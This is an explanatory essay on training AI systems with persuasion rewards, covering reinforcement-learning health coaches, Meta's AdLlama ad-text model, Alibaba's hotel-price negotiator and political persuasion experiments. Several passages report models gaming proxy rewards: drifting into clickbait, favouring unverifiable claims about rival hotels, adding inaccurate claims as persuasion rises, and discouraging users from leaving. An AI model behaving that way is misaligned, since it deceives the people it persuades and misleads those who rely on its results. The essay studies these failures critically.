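A coach that gets the most effort from someone today may get less over the whole month. Albers and colleagues give the example of Martha, who wants to exercise but has no running shoes. Urging her to take a walk may work best this week, but telling her how to buy shoes makes later encouragement to run more likely to succeed. A pushy message may also get someone to walk today but annoy them so much that they ignore the next one.

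Reinforcement learning deals with this by maximising a discounted sum of rewards:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, and near 1 distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. In this invented two-step example, the reward is simply the effort a person puts in:

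| Message today | Effort today | Effort next time | Total with γ = 0.5 | Total with γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushy | 8 | 3 | 9.5 | 10.55 |
| Gentle | 6 | 6 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

The pushy message scores higher whenever the discount factor γ is below two thirds. Albers and colleagues set γ to 0.85, so a reward ten conversations later counts for about a fifth as much as an immediate one. They still favoured early rewards somewhat because an early failure might make people less receptive or drive them away.

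To plan ahead, the algorithm needs an estimate of how each strategy changes people's states. It calculated this from 516 people's first two conversations, in which Sam picked strategies at random. Random choice avoids a problem with the charity recordings, where persuaders may have turned to guilt because they were already failing to persuade.

From the third conversation on, the researchers compared four versions of the coach. These are the average efforts people reported:

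| How the coach chose a strategy | First activity (random choice) | Third activity | Fourth activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on average | 5.55 | 5.49 | 5.59 |
| Best for the person's present state | 5.54 | 5.20 | 5.46 |
| Best for present and future states | 5.48 | 5.32 | 5.88 |
| The same, giving more weight to data from similar people | 5.45 | 5.29 | 5.11 |

The version that took future states into account ended highest, but its gain of 0.4 points is only 0.14 standard deviations. Albers and colleagues estimated a 39% probability that the more elaborate versions raised effort more, and a 70% probability that their advantage grew between the third and fourth activities. By the scale they used, neither probability is worth betting on. The second was 96% among people who found the activities interesting and relevant, but people rated the activities only at the end, when the coaching might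 already have influenced their answers.

In *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach*, Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2023) used the full data, which cover 2,366 persuasive attempts on 671 people, to simulate a longer course of coaching. They started with equal numbers of people in each of the eight states. After 20 rounds of the best strategies, 63% were in the state with the most expected effort and 7% were in the state with the least. After 100 rounds, the average reward was 0.17 with the best strategies and 0.02 with an even mix of all five. The simulation leaves out fatigue, because it assumes that people respond to the hundredth message as they did to the first.

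### What happened to people's steps

Users of HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks, are known to tire of its suggestions. In its first trial, 37 inactive adults used it for six weeks. According to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a suggestion raised step counts by 24%, but mostly early in the trial.

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, designed a learning algorithm for the next version, which decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion. It keeps track of a "dosage":

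new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision

A suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. The algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would increase walking over the next 30 minutes, and how much it would reduce later walking given the current dosage. It tends to send the suggestion when the estimated gain exceeds the estimated loss. Liao and colleagues chose this shortcut over full planning because planning far ahead makes estimates noisy and learning slow, and users may lose interest before the algorithm has learned anything.

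The largest trial used an algorithm without such a correction. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 unpaid Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no extra messages. The other three received one message a day, chosen at random, based on an initial survey, or by a learning algorithm. The algorithm's reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after a message. The table shows how many more daily steps the algorithm's group gained than each of the other groups.

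| Compared with | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 |
| Messages based on the survey | 238 | 135 |

In the second month, only the lead over the group without messages was statistically significant. That lead was equal to about 4% of the 5,618 steps a day that participants had walked before the trial. Lee and colleagues suspect that the lead shrank because the reward covered only the immediate response (γ = 0 in the discounted sum) and did not account for whether people would keep going.

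*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer-lasting gain from a smaller trial, which analysed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression over 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by an estimated 19% among people sent text messages chosen by an algorithm, 1.6% among those sent random messages, and 3.9% among those sent only a weekly question about their mood.

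However, the algorithm's group started lower and ended at an estimated 3,800 steps a day, compared with 3,760 for random messages and 3,620 for the mood question, so some of its gain may be a recovery from an unusually low start. The algorithm also skipped the motivational message on only 9% of days, compared with 24% under random choice, so the gain could come from more messages rather than better ones. The researchers fitted a straight line to all 24 weeks, which could hide a late decline.

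Other evidence on adaptive prompts is just as uncertain. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a 2026 systematic review, pooled four randomised trials and found an average gain of 534 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147.

People may enjoy talking to a coach built on a language model without walking more. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Bloom, an activity app with such a coach. People with the coach spent five times as long in the app as people without it, and their attitudes to exercise improved, but both groups were about equally active. A reward for time spent in the app would still have favoured the coach. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned randomised trial of an assistant that combines reinforcement learning with a language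 model.

### Rewarding how exercise feels

People who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep it up, so a coaching app could be rewarded for users' enjoyment instead of their steps. Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, designed such a system for 75 heart patients over 36 weeks. The app decides 12 times a week whether to suggest activity, and the reward is an estimate of how patients feel about being active, based mainly on a weekly questionnaire. The algorithm must therefore estimate which of the week's 12 decisions improved a single score.

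Liu and colleagues tested their designs on simulated patients modelled on 28 people from an earlier trial. A weekly discount factor of 0.9 worked better than 0.5, which gives little weight to anything more than two weeks away. But with 0.9 the standard algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random, because the longer-term goal, though better, is hard to learn from so little data. The only version that did better than random divided the weekly reward among the 12 decisions, using what happened after each one, such as the steps in the next four hours. Its advantage was small in the simulation closest to the earlier trial.

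Asking people how they feel can also tire them. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) describes simulations based on 42 HeartSteps participants. Always asking worked best when the questions did no harm, but never asking worked best when the questions had even a small negative effect.

### Does the user's own goal make the reward safe?

When the user chooses the goal, one conflict of interest is removed, because the coach isn't trying to raise money for somebody else. But the reward is still a proxy for reaching that goal. Sam was rewarded for the effort people reported putting into preparatory activities, and the study did not test whether they went on to quit.

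People can easily exaggerate how much effort they made. Albers and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on their answers, which removes one reason to exaggerate. But Sam complimented people who reported a lot of effort, and some may have wanted to please it. In *Dyadic Physical Activity Planning with a Virtual Coach*, Ștefan (2023) rewarded a coach for how satisfied, committed and confident people said they were at the end of a planning conversation. In simulation, the coach brought 82% of people to a state in which they were likely to commit to a walking plan, compared with 74% when it used a fixed order of strategies. People who commit to a plan at the end of a conversation may not follow it, just as people may not keep their promises to the charity.

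Even honest reports of improvement can mislead about its cause. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) reports a 60-day trial in which symptoms of depression fell by 25% across 1,121 adults. Personalised messages had no significant advantage over random ones or simple questions about mood. A reward for each person's improvement would have credited the messages with recoveries that were happening anyway.

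Users who leave also distort the average. Suppose a coach has 60 keen users who put in an effort of 7 and 40 reluctant ones who put in 3, for an average of 5.4. A pushier coach drives away all the reluctant users without making the others try harder. The average of the remaining reports rises to 7, although total effort has fallen from 540 to 420. Counting missing reports as zero would not help on Sam's scale, where zero means average effort, because a struggling user who left would score higher than one who stayed and tried a little.

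These gaps are common. Of the 760 people who started Sam's first conversation, 671 supplied data the algorithm could use and 518 completed the fifth. In the Fitbit trial, 1,522 people withdrew and another 1,511 recorded too few days of steps. Withdrawals were most common in the group without messages, and a test by Lee and colleagues indicated that the data were not missing completely at random. Liu and colleagues treat an unanswered survey as a sign that the app has become a burden.

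People may also stop wanting the change they asked for. Sam asked in every conversation how people felt about the activity, but used the answers to decide how to persuade them. Someone who doesn't feel like doing an activity may need encouragement or may no longer want to quit smoking, and rewarding effort favours persuasion in both cases. Aguilera and colleagues let participants end the messages by texting "STOP", so they could leave without arguing with the coach. But a policy that values future rewards can increase its reward by discouraging people from leaving, and this danger is greater for companion chatbots rewarded for return visits.

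Users who agree to a goal may still not agree to every method. In her doctoral thesis, *Psychology-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situated Virtual Coaching in Smoking Cessation*, Albers (2025) reports that smokers and experts disagreed about which activities help. For example, smokers did not always accept that exercise makes quitting easier. She therefore gave a second coach activities meant to change smokers' beliefs about what is useful. Giving people good reasons to change their minds is rational persuasion, but it also changes the beliefs they use to judge the coach's advice.

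Limiting the system to a short list of messages probably protects users more than letting them choose the goal does. Sam could not invent a personal history or a frightening statistic, because the researchers had written its messages in advance. In the Fitbit trial, behavioural experts wrote or checked all of the roughly 155 messages, though some messages were still worded as if everyone had stairs or pavements nearby. A language model trained on the same rewards would have far more ways to earn them, because it could write its own messages.

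### Who should get human help

Smoking kills more than 8 million people a year. More than two thirds of adult smokers in the United States want to quit, but most attempts without help fail, and professional help is scarce and expensive. An automated coach with a small effect can still be worthwhile if it costs little and the alternative is no help.

Albers studied which users of a virtual coach should also receive limited human support. In an experiment, 679 people who smoked or vaped daily used the coach, and psychology students wrote feedback messages to some of them. In simulations based on the results, more human feedback generally led to more effort over time, but the coach could withhold it from people in about half of the states without a large drop in effort.

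An algorithm that maximises total benefit gives human feedback first to people who want it and are already doing well. Albers points out that this is only one principle for allocating scarce medical resources. Under others, feedback would go first to the people who want help most, or to those least likely to quit without it. These principles conflict because people who were doing badly tended not to want human feedback and benefited less from it. Giving them more means going against some people's wishes and accepting a smaller total benefit.

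## Facebook advertisements and price negotiation: rewarding commercial results

A business can often record what people did without asking them, whereas a coach has to ask smokers how hard they tried. Facebook logs every view of an advertisement and every click on it, so its owner, Meta, can see how thousands of people reacted to the same text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these records to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. AdLlama doesn't converse with the people it is meant to persuade, but it is trained like a dialogue model, and Meta tested it on a very large scale.

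### From old advertisements to a reward

AdLlama suggests variations on an advertiser's text inside a Facebook tool for creating advertisements. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions. Earlier models in this tool were trained to imitate advertisements rewritten by a larger language model, and later by paid writers as well. Jiang and colleagues continued the training with a method they call reinforcement learning with performance feedback, which uses click rates instead of raters' labels.

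1. Some advertisers had already tried several texts of their own in one advertisement, with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one with the higher click rate (clicks divided by views) as better. They used only texts with at least 2,000 views, which gave about 7 million pairs.
2. They trained a reward model to give each text a score *r*, so that the scores predict which text in a pair did better:

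   probability that A beats B = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

   A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%.
3. AdLlama then wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and training maximised

   average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy) − α × length

The last term is there because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

On new pairs, the reward model picked the text with the higher click rate 57% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, but the recorded click rates are noisy. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, and each gets 2,000 views. They will average 60 and 64 clicks, but the better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even someone who knew the true rates would do little better than the reward model on such a pair.

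During policy training the scores rose reliably, but the texts eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues recognised this as over-optimisation and kept a version from before the decline. They chose it using a small number of human preference labels and a second reward model trained on different data, so they still needed people to read the texts even though each comparison was based on thousands of views.

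### Ten weeks with 34,849 advertisers

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave American advertisers either AdLlama or the better of the two imitation models. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations.

| Measure | Imitation model | AdLlama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate, adjusted for differences between advertisers | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Click rate, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
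| Variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

The adjusted figure is the main result. Its p-value is 0.03, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably raised the click rate, but by an uncertain amount. Clicks per advertiser also rose significantly. The numbers of advertisements and views did not change significantly.

Because Meta assigned the models at random, the test is good evidence that giving advertisers AdLlama led to more clicks, but weaker evidence that AdLlama wrote better text. Advertisers with AdLlama ran more variations of each advertisement, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they liked the suggestions. Facebook's delivery system, the software that selects which advertisements each user sees, favours the variations that perform best, so more variations could raise the click rate even if the average text were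 no better.

### Did the words earn the clicks?

Whether someone clicks also depends on the product, the time of year and who is looking. A factor that affects both the text and the outcome is a confounder, and it can make a text look more persuasive than it is. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of a rental site where listings described as "affordable" get more bookings because they are cheap. A model trained on those bookings might also describe a luxury riverside property as affordable.

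Training can amplify such a coincidence. On a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores, apparently because more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, though the greeting had played no part in the votes, and trained models on the result. A model trained to imitate the answers wrote "Happy" in 13.7% of its own, close to the share of days that are Mondays. After further training to prefer higher-scoring answers, it did so in 21.2%.

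The pairs in AdLlama's training data prevent most mistakes of this kind. A cheap product or a striking image helps both texts in a pair, so it cannot explain why one did better. Jiang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the click rates of individual texts, and it was worse at telling similar texts apart.

But the two texts may not have reached the same people. According to MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*, the feature that supplied the pairs shows whichever combination of texts Facebook's system expects to do best. In this invented example, text A is better with every kind of user:

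| | Keen clickers | Other users | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 100 clicks from 2,000 views | 80 clicks from 8,000 views | 1.8% |
| Text B | 320 clicks from 8,000 views | 16 clicks from 2,000 views | 3.4% |

Text B wins the comparison because the system showed it mostly to people who click a lot. The reward model would learn to score B's wording higher.

Braun and Schwartz (2024) documented this kind of uneven delivery in an online advertising experiment. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, then measured it in 181,890 of the A/B tests that advertisers run on Meta's platforms (*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, 2025). They compared the audiences of the two versions on characteristics such as age, location and past activity. In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard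 deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In tests that compare people eligible to see a campaign with people who are not, only 0.16% of the differences were that large.

The imbalance in AdLlama's training pairs may be smaller, because many of those A/B tests compared campaigns that differed in more than their text. In the 20 tests where the versions had the same objective, target audience, budget, bidding and placement, Burtch and colleagues found no sign of imbalance, but that is a small sample. Still, Jiang and colleagues go too far when they attribute the differences in click rate "directly to the ad body text". Their live test randomised advertisers, so uneven delivery in the training data does not invalidate its result, but AdLlama may have learned some wording that has no effect on readers.

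One remedy is to estimate how much a confounder contributed and subtract it:

outcome = effect of the text + effect of the confounder + noise

Loghmani tested this on simulated rewards for sports headlines, where a positive tone and the mention of a popular team both raised the reward. A model trained on the raw reward mentioned East Coast teams, the most popular, about 1,190 times in 3,000 headlines. With the correction, it mentioned them about 530 times and wrote more positive headlines. The method removes only the confounders that developers know about and have recorded.

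Showing readers different texts at random also accounts for unknown confounders. Loghmani compared randomised and logged data using headline tests from the news site Upworthy. Models trained on randomised comparisons scored 0.82 at ranking new headlines, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained on one logged headline per test scored 0.74, but they also had only about a quarter as many headlines to learn from.

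### What a click leaves out

Even a click that the ad's text caused is only a proxy for a purchase, which Jiang and colleagues write is usually the true goal. They used clicks because purchases are rare and therefore noisy. They report no data on purchases, so their claim that AdLlama substantially improves advertisers' return on investment goes beyond what they measured. Like the charity's promises, clicks can rise without bringing in more money, because the extra clicks may come from people who are only curious.

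In its "Lift" tests, Meta withholds a campaign from a random group of users and compares their purchases with those of users who could see it. A Lift test of AdLlama's advertisements against the imitation model's could show which brought in more sales.

The researchers did not measure whether buyers regretted their purchases or whether the advertisements were true. Advertisers must approve each text before it runs, and they know their own products, so they can catch some false claims, but they have less reason to reject an exaggeration that sells. In simulated sales contests, models trained to win customers also made more deceptive claims.

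Randomised data do not solve this problem, because readers do click on sensational text. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes a model fine-tuned on the results of A/B tests of headlines. The share of its headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, and its vocabulary narrowed. The proposed remedy is to give the model tested explanations of why people click, such as curiosity or a clear protagonist, along with the results. *Improving GenAI Content by Teaching AI the Why* (Sudhir, 2026) presents this as a way to avoid the drift towards clickbait. It may produce better headlines, but it still does not measure whether readers were glad they clicked.

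### A negotiator that calls hotels

Fliggy, the online travel agency of the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a dialogue model to persuade hotel managers to lower their room prices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained the model with a method they call Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization. They rewarded replies that seemed persuasive and followed the rules, rather than rewarding the commercial result as in AdLlama's training. They counted agreements only afterwards, in a live test.

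The model receives a target price and a higher maximum price. With a target of 100 and a maximum of 120, it accepts an offer of 90 at once. If the manager offers 110, it responds positively but argues that 100 would attract more guests, and accepts 110 if that fails. If the manager wants 130, the model may try to persuade them twice before it ends the call.

The reward has three parts:

- A reward model, trained on 6,632 examples with preference labels, scores how well a reply matches what experts and human negotiators prefer.
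- Another language model acts as a judge. It scores empathy, progress and adherence to the procedure, and takes off points for mistakes such as continuing to haggle after the manager has agreed.
- Simple software rules look for faults such as mixed languages, broken formatting and internal terms like "work-order".

The judge and the rules only adjust the reward model's score. The system adds their scores, limits the sum *E* to between −100 and 100, and calculates

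reward = learned score × (1 + E/100) if the learned score is positive

reward = learned score × (1 − E/100) if the learned score is negative

| Learned score | Judge and rules (E) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 3 |
| 2 | −50 | 1 |
| 2 | −100 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −50 | −1.5 |

This keeps training stable, but it means the rules can cancel the reward for a smooth reply that breaks them without ever making it negative. In the table, such a reply earns 0, which is still more than the −1 earned by a clumsy reply that breaks no rule.

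Fliggy needed rules against over-promising because a promise is an easy way to get a manager to agree. For example, the model could guarantee more bookings, which the agency can't ensure. The call would count as a success, but the agency would later have to deal with a hotel that no longer trusted it. Language models trained as assistants also tend to offer too much help, such as promising to call back or to handle an unrelated complaint. The instructions therefore forbid over-promising, and the judge penalises offers of services the agency doesn't provide. When the developers notice a new kind of failure in live calls, they add a rule or change the judge's instructions and train again.

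These rules work best on faults that software can recognise from the text alone. An earlier version of the paper, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), includes the model's instructions, which forbid it to make things up and state that it has only the target and current prices. Yet in one training example, the preferred reply to a manager includes the claim that nearby hotels are lowering their prices. The rejected reply proposes the same new price without that claim. In another example, a manager asks whether there would be any profit left, and the preferred reply is "Of course there would—please don't joke."

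Both claims may be true, but the model has no information to verify them. The reward model learns that experts prefer such claims, and a search for forbidden words won't find them. Zhuang and colleagues tracked persuasiveness during training with a separate scoring guide, which gives only 5 of its 100 points to compliance and truthfulness.

Three experts rated the replies in 30 real conversations. The finished model averaged 4.63 out of 5, compared with 3.43 for the starting model and 4.30 for the best alternative training method. On 45 conversations chosen because an earlier model had made mistakes in them, the finished model fixed 93% of the problems. Training the model simply to imitate good replies fixed just as many, but only 31% of the cases had no faults left, compared with 76% for the new method.

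The live A/B test covered 9,653 conversations and compared the model with Fliggy's existing system, which works by classifying what the manager wants.

| Measure | Existing system | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in which the hotel responded after the opening line | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| Price requests that ended in agreement | 19.3% | 25.3% |

Both differences are highly significant, and Zeng, Chen and colleagues write that a success rate of about 25% is comparable to human negotiators' results. But the test compares two entirely different systems, so it can't show how much the mix of rewards contributed. The other trained models were not stable or compliant enough to use in phone calls.

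The new model may also have got more agreements mainly because its opening line got more managers to talk. Dividing agreements by responses gives similar rates, about 41% for the existing system and 43% for the new one. The comparison is rough, because one measure counts calls and the other counts price requests, and the additional managers who stayed on the line may have been harder to persuade. The researchers treat the response rate as a sign that the caller sounds human, and El-Sayed and colleagues list seeming human as a mechanism of persuasion.

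Fliggy describes the goal as a deal that benefits both sides, with travellers paying less and hotels filling more rooms. Neither live measure tracks whether hotels fill more rooms. A manager who cut the price from 130 to 110 would count as a success whether or not the hotel gained bookings.

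## Political persuasion: changed opinions and actual actions

A political campaign has to ask people what they think, because it can't log opinions the way Facebook logs clicks. Researchers at several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have surveyed people's opinions on a very large scale and trained a reward model on the answers. In later experiments, many of the same researchers tested whether the methods that change opinions also lead people to act.

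### Measuring a change of opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with British adults. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, who discussed 707 political positions with 19 language models. One position was that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive.

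Each person first answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse), and whether it would have good consequences. The average of the three answers measured their opinion. They then talked for two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them without revealing that goal. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and afterwards they answered the same questions again.

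A control group talked to a model about something harmless, such as cats or office work. The persuasive effect is the average final opinion of the people a model tried to persuade, minus that of the control group. In the first experiment, the effect was 6.1 points for a 200-word message written by GPT-4o and about 9 points for a conversation with GPT-4o.

### A reward model for changed minds

Hackenburg and colleagues turned these answers into a training signal in four steps.

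1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, together with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into overlapping pieces: the first turn, the first two turns, the first three, and so on. A seven-turn conversation gives seven training examples, all with the same final result.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a piece and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict the person's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped to prevent overfitting.
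4. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

This method, known as best-of-*n* sampling, doesn't change the persuading model's parameters, which limits how much its behaviour can change. Suppose the model uses a certain argument in 1% of its replies, and the reward model always ranks that argument first. At least one of 12 candidates will contain the argument 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11% of the time, so people will see it in about 11% of replies. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty could raise the argument's frequency from 1% to well over half of replies.

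The researchers also tried simple imitation. They predicted each person's final opinion from their first opinion, their background and the issue, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. Training models to copy 9,270 of these conversations hardly helped. One likely reason is that some people moved a long way because they were easy to persuade, and a model that copies their conversations also copies the sentences that made no difference. The reward model instead compares 12 replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation.

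The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Reward model choosing replies for open-weight models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
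| Reward model choosing replies for commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Imitating the most persuasive conversations | 7.3 | 0.3 (not significant) |

In the paper's preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could build a persuasive model if it had the conversations to train the reward model on.

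Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their replies are more uniform and give the reward model less to choose from, the researchers suggest. The reward model also chose only among replies that followed the same randomly assigned strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. A reward model that could choose between strategies would probably do better, and reinforcement learning might too.

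However, training on measured opinion change does not always work. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 835 people in which preference pairs built from such measurements added no significant gain to supervised training on persuasive arguments.

Personalisation had a small effect, even when the model or the reward model was given people's age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion. It added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than one point. In these experiments, the model's training and instructions mattered more than tailoring messages to individuals, which many people worry AI will use to persuade voters.

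### More claims, and less accurate ones

Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies. It beat storytelling, appeals to moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first asks about the other person's views and listens. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change.

Hackenburg and colleagues had one language model extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and another check them by searching the web. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose:

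- The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from open-weight models by 2.2 points. Imitation, which did not make them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower than the August 2024 version.
- Instructions to use facts and evidence reduced the March version's share from 78% to 62%.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that persuasive training and prompting work largely by getting models to supply more information. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions. It probably explains less of the reward model's effect, because the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of its 2.3 points. Unless those claims were unusually convincing, the reward model also favoured some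 other feature of persuasive replies.

False claims do not seem to be why people changed their minds. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same number of claims, those with a larger share of inaccurate claims did not change opinions more. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones to give.

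This is a little reassuring, because a model would not have to lie to earn the reward. But the reward does not require accuracy. According to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), reinforcement learning on persuasive success alone substantially increases misaligned behaviour, which can include fabrication.

The most persuasive conversations also contained more inaccurate claims. The researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. These shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% (about seven) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% (about one) in the average conversation.

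### From opinions to signatures

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured opinions and actions in the same conversations. Their two experiments produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each person discussed a real petition, such as one to reduce child poverty or protect trees, with a commercial model instructed to get them to sign it.

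To sign the petition, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who finished, so someone who agreed to sign and then closed the page did not count. This avoids the problem in the charity dialogues, where agreement was a poor measure because people did not always do what they promised.

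In the first experiment, people who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who talked about a neutral topic. They also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus pay. In the second experiment, which used newer models, different strategies and some new petitions, the increase in signing was 19.7 points.

The researchers then asked whether the conditions that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment tested five models with three kinds of instruction each, making 15 conditions. The correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

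These correlations are very uncertain because there are so few conditions. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Random error in the measured effects also pulls a correlation towards zero. So the experiments rule out a close match in the first case, but not a moderate relationship. In the second case, even a strong relationship is possible.

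The results for information are better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In both experiments, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on opinion, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and the effect on signing were −0.15 and −0.16. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how to act and 20.6 for leading them through increasingly specific commitments. A combined strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques, raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

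Part of the explanation may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. Facts can make an opponent less opposed to a cause without making them want to sign anything. Supporters have little room to become more supportive, but some may never have got round to signing. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions only seemed to change less because they were already near the top of the scale, but this did not explain the pattern.

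### What a reward for opinions would select

If a model could choose freely among the eight strategies, rewarding it for changed opinions would probably push it towards facts about the issue. It would then collect about 75 fewer signatures per 1,000 conversations than a model that used the combined strategy. It would still collect about 160 more than a neutral conversation, so changed opinions would be of some use as a proxy. But a developer who measured only opinions couldn't tell that another strategy would collect more signatures.

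Rewarding a model for signatures also has drawbacks. Some of the strategies in the second experiment produced no significant change in opinion, and a model rewarded for signatures could concentrate on people who already agree. That may be what the campaign wants, but it is of little use for training a model to change people's opinions. The reward could also make the model less scrupulous. Of the eight strategies, presenting facts about the issue is the most obvious case of rational persuasion, provided the facts are true. Securing one small commitment after another works partly by making it awkward to stop, and another strategy asks people to imagine how much they will regret doing nothing. Both are closer to pressure. The differences in signing were modest, but training could amplify them.

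Hackenburg and colleagues warn that they paid participants, who therefore gave the model more attention than most people would give a political chatbot they came across online. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the donations were only a few pence. The results may not carry over to decisions such as whether to get vaccinated.

### The price of a real action

If actions matter more than opinions, it seems natural to train on actions. The difficulty is that each one carries very little information. Suppose *n* people talk to each of two versions of a model, and a share *p* of them sign. Chance alone gives the difference between the two signing rates a standard error of

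√(2p(1 − p)/n)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% level of significance, δ has to be about 2.8 times as large as this standard error. Solving for *n*, and rounding 2 × 2.8² to 16, gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

If 30% of people sign and one version raises that by 2 percentage points, each group needs 16 × 0.3 × 0.7/0.02², or 8,400 people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues paid about £12 an hour, and their conversations lasted about seven minutes. At that rate, the conversations for both groups would cost about £23,500, excluding the rest of the survey.

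Detecting a change in opinions takes far fewer people than detecting a change in actions. Each person gives a number from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, and their first answer predicts much of their second. The standard errors in the *Science* paper imply that final opinions vary by about 15 points around that prediction. Detecting a 2-point difference therefore takes about 16 × 15²/2² = 900 people in each group.

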